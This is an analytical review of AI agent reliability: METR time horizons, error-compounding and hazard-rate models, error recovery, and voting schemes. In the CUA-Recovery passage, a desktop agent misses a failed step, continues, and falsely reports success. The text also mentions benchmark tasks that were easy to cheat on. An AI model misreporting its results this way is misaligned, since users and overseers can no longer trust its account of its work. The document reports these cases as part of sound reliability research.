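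Errors in the task lengths also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, shrinking the gap by roughly two fifths, though Barry considered both corrections very uncertain. By contrast, leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the 80% horizon of most recent models.

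A defender of the slow claim could fairly object that failures on trivial tasks should not be smoothed away. An agent that can finish a ten-hour project but sometimes fails a five-minute job is hard to leave unsupervised, which is what people mean by unreliable. But occasional failures on short tasks are evidence of a low background rate of failure at every length, rather than evidence that dependability on long tasks is falling further behind, as the February figures suggested.

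It is also doubtful that the test can measure a separate gap for each model. When Barry made all models share one value of β, the curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the alternatives. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared version beat METR's original on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A shared β makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons identical for every model, so both horizons must have the same doubling time. Its better predictions mean that differences between models are too small, or the data too noisy, for separate estimates to help, but they do not rule out a modest widening of the gap.

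Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments. The spline was close to METR's line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 30-minute task was therefore hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

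This flat stretch also affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In the simpler of their two models, the two horizons are the same distance apart in difficulty for every AI. In the flat stretch, where longer tasks are only slightly harder, that distance covers a wide range of task lengths. The gap should therefore be widest for AIs whose 80% horizon is in or below the flat stretch and whose 50% horizon is above it, and should narrow once both exceed 30 minutes. Opus 4.6 should then have a smaller gap than GPT-5, but METR's February figures suggested the opposite.

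### How uncertain are the horizons themselves?

The flat stretch also makes comparisons between horizons misleading. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They ranked the models by a general ability score, and once rescaled, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's graph therefore seems to track progress on these tasks well, even where its units of human time are doubtful.

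The choice of curve matters more for describing how dependable models are than for ranking them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, an assumption related to survival models of failure. On mathematical programming problems, the two curves gave very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people timed and the tasks chosen, not as fixed properties of a model.

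*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), is the most direct test of METR's timings. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, ignoring failed human attempts and the small number of people behind many averages. ErnestScribbler included these uncertainties in the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as expected if people tend to fail the longest tasks.

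A 2.3-fold error matters little for forecasts that depend on the trend. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. The estimated trend itself could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

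The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon because it is more sensitive to differences in difficulty between tasks that take people equally long. In February 2026, Jonas Moss analysed METR's data with an item-response model, which is used in educational testing to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. In that model, the differences in difficulty change the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

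The effect can be this large because there are two reasonable ways to define the 80% horizon. The first is the task length beyond which an agent's success rate on tasks of typical difficulty falls below 80%. The second is the same measure for tasks drawn at random, some of which may be unusually hard for their length. An agent has to stick to much shorter tasks to average 80% on random ones. A firm needs the random-task figure unless it can pick out the hard tasks in advance, as with the fixed agent's refunds.

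### Does reliability improve more slowly?

If the two horizons keep growing at the same rate, reliability at the 80% level follows capability after a fixed delay. When the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the delay is 2.3 doublings. That was about 16 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and is just over eight months at the rate METR reported in November 2026. The shared growth rate is evidence against the strong version of the slow claim, in which reliability has its own, slower trend. The delay is closer to the short lag that the fast claim predicts, at least on software tasks that a program can check.

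The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long each nine takes. For a task of fixed length, the odds of failure are (t/h)^β. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86, and each doubling of the horizon cuts those odds by 45%. Adding a nine requires a roughly tenfold cut, which takes just under four doublings, or about 14 months at the November rate. If the 80% horizon is one tenth of the 50% horizon, it takes five and a half doublings, or about 20 months. These figures are much closer to the six months per nine that would fit *AI 2027* than to five years, but they assume that the trend continues and that the curve holds at success rates far above 80%.

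The second assumption is the weaker one. For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, the same formula gives very different results depending on the size of the gap:

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is one fifth | Task length if the 80% horizon is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 47 seconds |
| 99.9% | 32 seconds | 1 second |

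A twofold disagreement about the 80% horizon, which is within the range of Barry's alternative curves, becomes tenfold at 99%. In one of the alternatives, Barry assumed a small background rate of failure and capped the chance of success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. Under that cap, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, because it can't reach 99.9% reliability on even the shortest task. Further doublings of its 50% horizon would not change that, so developers would have to find and remove the cause of the lapses.

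The table also covers only the kind of task METR tests, and horizons for ordinary work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, but it expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80% because those two are so similar. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from two fairly low success rates to one at which failures are twenty times rarer than at 80%. To check it, METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time reliably. Confirming a 99% success rate at a single task length, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 different tasks without a failure. Time Horizon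 1.1 has only 228 tasks, with lengths from about a second to 30 hours.

Faulty tasks would be a problem here too, as they were in τ-bench. When METR revised its original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Such faults have a limited effect on a 50% horizon, but if an error makes one task in fifty impossible to pass, even a perfect agent will score only 98%.

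## Do small errors compound until long tasks fail?

METR's curves show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent has to close a company's monthly accounts in n steps. It gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is then p^n.

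An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes it about 90% of the time. The two agents would look almost identical in a test of single steps, despite the large difference in how often they complete the whole task.

By the same formula, the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps and a 90% chance of completing one of 10. At 99.9%, those lengths rise to 693 and 105 steps. An agent with one-tenth the error rate per step can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

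Both sides of the debate can use this arithmetic. A defender of the slow claim can point out that an agent needs 99.99% reliability per step to complete a 100-step job 99% of the time, so an agent that does very well in short tests may still be useless for long projects. A defender of the fast claim can reply that improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but turns a one-hour agent into a ten-hour one. The formula doesn't determine how quickly the error rate falls, and it holds only if errors are equally likely at every step, independent and impossible to repair.

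### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue that language models have a basic flaw. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. In March 2024, LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". He thought that developers could train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining questions were far too varied to cover.

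Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. With a 1% chance of a fatal error per token, half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Agents now write far more than that in a single task. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, the formula implies only about seven fatal errors per million tokens. Either language models almost never get a token wrong, or most of their wrong tokens do little harm.

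Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for the second explanation. A clumsy synonym in the accounts changes nothing, while a wrong account number can ruin them. They cite research in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and they give these "key" tokens a separate error rate:

chance of success ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

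Here k of the n tokens are key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the model never makes a serious mistake on the rest. The chance of success is 0.99^90, or about 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

This slows the decline, but if 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, success still falls exponentially, about eleven times more slowly. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, because they think even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. The assumption is also less convincing for agents than for essays, because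 closing the accounts of twenty subsidiaries involves more decisions than closing those of one.

A more serious problem for LeCun's argument is that agents may recover from errors. Miranda suggests a model in which an agent is either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. If the agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 20% chance of getting back, it will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is. A commenter in *George Adams's Shortform*, a discussion about measuring very high reliability, gives typing as an example. Few people hit more than 99.9% of keys correctly, so the simple formula gives them a 0.005% chance of typing a 10,000-keystroke report correctly. They still hand in clean reports because they correct their typos. Agents can correct their mistakes too, but only if they notice them.

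### A test with a known number of steps

Testing p^n directly requires tasks with a known number of dependent steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of this kind, with up to 32 steps. In some, the model updated account balances or edited a short string repeatedly. In another, it followed a chain of hidden links, each visible only after the model had inspected the one before.

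Mittal's law is the simple model written with different symbols. It gives the chance of success as r^H, where r is the chance of getting one step right and H is the number of steps. It fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the chain task, seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

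Some of the chain results fall much faster than the law predicts. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-link chains. Under the law, it should have completed 0.87², or 76%, of the sixteen-link chains, but it completed only 13%. One possible reason is that, in longer runs, the models more often produced output the software could not read as a valid action. Mittal also tested whether long inputs were to blame by shortening the history the model saw, but this made success fall faster with the number of steps.

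Mittal concludes that the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, rises during a run. Mittal infers this from average accuracy per step, which fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But that average includes steps taken after a mistake. An agent that gets one balance wrong will usually get later balances wrong too, so accuracy per step would fall even if the hazard rate were constant.

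The paper's projections need even more caution. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. Yet 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Mittal does not explain the difference, but averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty could produce it. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half its tasks and 23% on the other half, its average is 61%, but it completes about 46% of eight-step tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. The projections therefore do not follow from the stated law, and it would be a mistake to use them as forecasts for today's agents. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are years old.

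### Ord's half-life

Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative instead measured progress through a task by the time a person would need. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life.

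If the hazard rate is constant, dividing a task into parts doesn't change the chance of completing it. One 60-minute job is as risky as six 10-minute jobs, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This explains how an agent could manage one day's work but not two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

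The time horizon T_p at any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon, T_50:

T_p / T_50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If T_50 keeps doubling at a steady rate, the formula also gives the delay before agents can do a task of the same length at the higher success rate. Ord assumed a doubling every seven months. The last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T_50 | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
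|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |

Each further nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter, and it takes 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. Ord estimated that each nine would take about two years, but at the faster rate it takes about one. On these assumptions, if agents now have an even chance of completing a day-long project, then in just under two years they will complete such projects 99% of the time.

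A constant hazard could explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both. But any other curve that keeps its shape as models improve would also explain this. Ord judged by eye that his constant-hazard curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

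Human success rates depart much further from the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them 25% at three hours, 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve hours, but at twelve hours they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the twelve-hour prediction, which is too high because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles instead of squaring it. People may do better on long tasks because they repair earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern even if each person has a constant hazard.

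*Agent economics a botec on feasibility* shows how a sceptic can use the half-life. Its back-of-the-envelope model combines Ord's curve with the cost of running AI. An agent that has to start again after every failure needs an average of two attempts for a task one half-life long, and 1,024 for a task ten half-lives long. Human costs rise only in proportion to task length, so people are cheaper beyond a certain length. Making the agent's computing ten times cheaper increases that length by only a little over three half-lives.

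Reliability matters more here than price, as in the model, but the model's assumption about restarting is severe. If someone could easily check the work after every half-life, the agent would need about two attempts per stretch, or about 20 short attempts in total, instead of 1,024 attempts at the whole task. The half-life is also unlikely to stay fixed, because it is the same quantity as the 50% horizon, which METR found was doubling every few months.

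### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which allows the hazard to change:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale and κ determines how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as with a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

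Every model had a κ below 1. The best models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a κ of about 0.37. Larger and newer models had much lower hazards overall, but their κ showed no clear trend. If the curve describes what happens during a task, an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls as the task goes on, but less steeply than a person's, and more powerful models have not closed that gap.

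Ord accepted the result. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. What persuaded Ord was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A falling hazard is good news for tasks longer than the 50% horizon and bad news for shorter ones. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two curves give these task lengths:

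| Success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

With a κ of 0.6, each extra nine of reliability makes the horizon 46 times shorter, so gaining a nine at the same task length takes five and a half doublings of the horizon, or about 20 months at METR's November rate. The revision therefore lengthens the wait for high reliability, even though it suggests that agents recover from difficulties in long tasks better than Ord first thought.

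METR's data can't show whether the Weibull curve is better than the logistic one. The Weibull fit better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton compared and the logistic for the other seven, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the evidence lies. At 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that it could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates. Ord fairly calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires that level of reliability.

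Claude Opus 4.5's results were also puzzling. Ord expected it to have a low κ, as people do, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Instead, its κ was similar to that of other models and its λ was similar to that of people. Ord suspected that this was noise. A deeper problem, which Hamilton also mentions, is that METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder, so a curve that compares different tasks may not describe how risk changes during any one of them.

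### Why a horizon curve can't show what happens inside a task

An agent's average hazard can fall over time even if its hazard on each task stays constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy for their length, with a constant 5% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The average hazard in the first hour is 27.5%. By the eleventh hour, almost all the hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard among the remaining tasks is about 5%. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent became more careful as it worked.

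Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if METR's logistic curve has a slope β of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly. So can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The Weibull curve is similarly ambiguous. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that the shape parameter within individual tasks, which Zhao calls k, is at least 0.6. In a simulation with a constant hazard within every task, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the values for the leading models in Hamilton's analysis. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not resolve the ambiguity, because the curve doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

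There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. In Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but less than one minute for tasks drawn at random. Part of that difference may come from poor estimates of task length. In the discussion below the analysis, a statistician who works with METR reports that a statistical model restricted to tasks people had timed gave recent AI models 80% horizons roughly twice as long as METR's method did.

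### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent several times on the same task supplies some of the missing information, because the task's difficulty stays the same. Suppose the cumulative risk of failure on a task of length t is Z(t/s)^k, where Z is how hard the task is for its length and s sets the time scale. A single run then succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The probability that r independent runs all succeed is exp(−rZ(t/s)^k), which equals the probability of one success on a task r^(1/k) times as long.

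If the hazard is constant, k is 1, so succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. The relationship still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Researchers can therefore estimate k by comparing the horizon for one success with the horizon for several successes.

Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that makes this comparison for four runs, using both releases of METR's data. If the hazard were constant, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the length at which one run does. If the hazard fell as steeply as a k of 0.6 implies, it would be about ten times shorter. If every task were either always or never solved, the two lengths would be the same. On average across models, it was actually 2.33 times shorter in the older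 release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one.

The results are therefore more consistent from run to run than either version of the survival model predicts. In Zhao's framework, the results correspond to a k of about 1.6, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task. In Zhao's own analysis, no model's data clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5, the data pointed against a falling hazard even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times to rule out shared technical faults.

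The newer release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs from separate batches, and three of those five showed the same result. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed, the evidence was no longer conclusive for any of the ten. The method also assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, that longer tasks do not vary more in difficulty than shorter ones, and that the logistic curve has the right form. Nobody can verify these assumptions from the run data alone.

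Even if they hold, a k above 1 could mean two things. Errors may accumulate during a task, so that a slightly wrong balance at step 10 causes bigger problems by step 50. Or tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately hard for AI, even if errors don't accumulate. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping the accounts after ten, twenty and forty steps. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so researchers can't use them to tell whether Ord's original hypothesis was too pessimistic or too optimistic about what happens within a task.

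### Random slips or missing abilities?

Agreement between runs is easier to interpret than the hazard rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with an expected 60% or so. Eight fair coin flips all match less than 1% of the time, so most of the expected 60% must come from tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. The additional agreement shows that tasks of the same length often fall clearly inside or outside what a model can do.

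Nguyen and Fithian give each task its own difficulty in their statistical model, but they still had to allow for extra agreement between runs of the same AI on the same task. Some tasks seem to suit one AI and not another, in ways that a single difficulty scale doesn't capture. An AI might complete a long data-processing job every time but always fail a shorter one because it misunderstands a particular file format.

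Many failures on METR's tasks are best explained by the model being unable to do the task, or unable to do it without help. Eight failures out of eight don't prove this on their own, because an agent that makes random slips throughout a 1,000-step task may have only a 1% chance of success and will usually fail every time. But random slips alone would not produce so much more agreement between attempts than the success curve predicts, or so small a drop between one success and four.

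Running the agent again helps with a random slip but not with a missing ability, so a firm gains less from repeated attempts than p^n implies. Better training can supply a missing ability, and an agent that always failed a task may then always succeed. This favours the fast claim, because agents then become more consistent as they become more capable. But if the missing abilities are numerous, specific to each field and hard to discover before an agent starts work, that favours the slow claim.

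Inconsistency was more prominent in the Princeton experiments, partly because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and many are well within or well beyond a given model's reach. A customer-service benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty will contain more borderline cases, which a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

Passing all eight attempts also doesn't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails a task 5% of the time will still pass all eight about two times in three, and one that fails 1% of the time will do so 92% of the time. Eight runs can show whether an agent is able to do a task, but they are too few to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%.

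## Can AI agents catch and repair their own errors?

The p^n model treats every wrong step as fatal. If an agent can notice and undo its mistakes, only those it misses or can't reverse do lasting damage. Suppose it makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, notices a share d of those mistakes, and fixes a share f of the ones it notices. Its lasting error rate is then

e × (1 − d × f)

An agent that closes a company's accounts in 100 steps and gets 1% of the steps wrong would succeed about 37% of the time if it repaired none of its mistakes. If it noticed 80% of its mistakes and fixed all of those, it would succeed 82% of the time. If one in five of the mistakes it noticed were irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, its success rate would fall to 70%. An agent that made mistakes at the same rate but noticed and fixed 98% of them would succeed 98% of the time.

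The speed of repair also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model like Miranda's, in which a run can go off track and recover, but adds permanent failure. At each step, an off-track run has a chance r of recovering and a chance b of failing permanently, so the probability that an error is eventually fatal is b/(b + r). If b is 5%, one error in five is fatal when r is 20%, and five in six are fatal when r is 1%.

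### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Language models are given a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any failure is a failure to carry out known steps.

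Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the task didn't require their extra knowledge.

If accuracy is the same at every step of a task, the length of task an agent can complete grows steeply as that accuracy rises, as in the p^n model. Each doubling of that length requires half the accuracy gain of the previous one, so progress on short tests can seem to stall while the length keeps doubling, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

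In the experiment, however, accuracy fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors can't explain the decline, though they might in Mittal's experiment. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in likely ways, and a string of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

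Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history but less accurate when the history contained errors, so making models larger did not solve the problem. Reasoning before answering did. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. Another possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning is dropped from the history, so they approach each turn afresh.

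Reasoning also lengthened the chain of steps a model could complete in one answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers at once. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Telling models to recheck their totals helped much less, partly because they made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

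A wrong total in this test does not make the next addition harder. In real work, though, an agent may save a wrong account number to a ledger and base later payments on it. Reasoning can stop a model from imitating its earlier mistakes, but the wrong number stays in the ledger until somebody finds and corrects it.

### How often do agents notice?

Newer models still miss many of their mistakes on realistic tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it.

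Wrong steps also came in clusters. In software repair, the agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step but 40% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may occur because hard tasks produce errors throughout, rather than because one error causes the next. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis that adjusted for differences between models and tasks, and the chance of a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was still 22.7 percentage points higher after an earlier departure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

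Feedback makes a large difference to whether agents recover from their errors. In software repair, agents missed 76% of their mistakes when reasoning on their own, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In terminal work, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery figures as indicative because they come from smaller samples.

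Agents that control robots also seem to benefit from visible feedback, since a dropped cup is easier to see than a wrong number in a spreadsheet. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), these agents recovered from 39% of the failures analysed within ten actions and from 58% by the end of the episode.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents using desktop software could recover from hidden errors. In one case, Kimi-K3 had to reorder a user's usual meal. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported success at step 43. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents and located the decision that had caused each failure. They then had each agent resume its own failed runs up to 25 steps after the error, without warning it about the error.

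No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors at any given delay. GPT-5.5 had the best completion rate, finishing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Noticing an error rarely led to a repair, as agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed the error and 12.2% of those in which they did not. Half of the errors took 17 steps or more to become obvious, and by then an agent often had to repair later work too.

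These figures would be misleading estimates of d and f in the formula above, because every error came from a run that had already failed. The sample therefore leaves out the mistakes that agents caught and fixed. From a fresh start, GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the shorter tasks from which the test was built, again in at least one of three attempts.

Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on about 8,600 examples of successful repairs, which raised the share of its own errors that it noticed from 20% to 35%. The same amount of training on error-free runs raised it only to 24%. Training on repairs also improved the model's performance on new tasks, including web tasks unlike those it had trained on. This favours the fast claim, because one kind of training improved both recovery and general performance. But the trained model rarely recovered fully, completing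 at most 4.7% of the tasks it had previously failed.

### Voting and retrying

Developers can also run an agent several times and compare the results. Suppose five independent attempts at a question are each right 90% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

If five attempts are each correct on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts failures more than tenfold. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 90%. If they all fail together on 5% of questions and are otherwise independent, its accuracy reaches about 95%, and extra votes add almost nothing.

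Voting doesn't help if most attempts are wrong, but a checker might. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, ten independent attempts contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A perfect checker would find it, whereas most of the ten would be right only 2% of the time. The checker has to be very good, though. If it accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong ones, and the software keeps the first answer accepted, the final result is right only about 75% of the time.

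Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in agents' runs. When Scout chose among five attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench, a test of terminal work, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task, the rate rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. General-purpose models were worse at finding mistakes, and the best of six located the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed software and terminal runs.

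### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Models that write out the whole solution at once usually fail beyond five or six disks.

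The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode, for each vote on each move. Every call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. Software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

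If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, a required lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake rises from almost zero to 99.9%. In the experiment, the system got every move right.

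This took more than three million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. But if each call had to make several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers rarely match exactly. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

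The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew the strategy in advance, each move had one right answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Errors were also close to independent. When the model attempted the same 10,000 moves in two trials, it got no move wrong in both.

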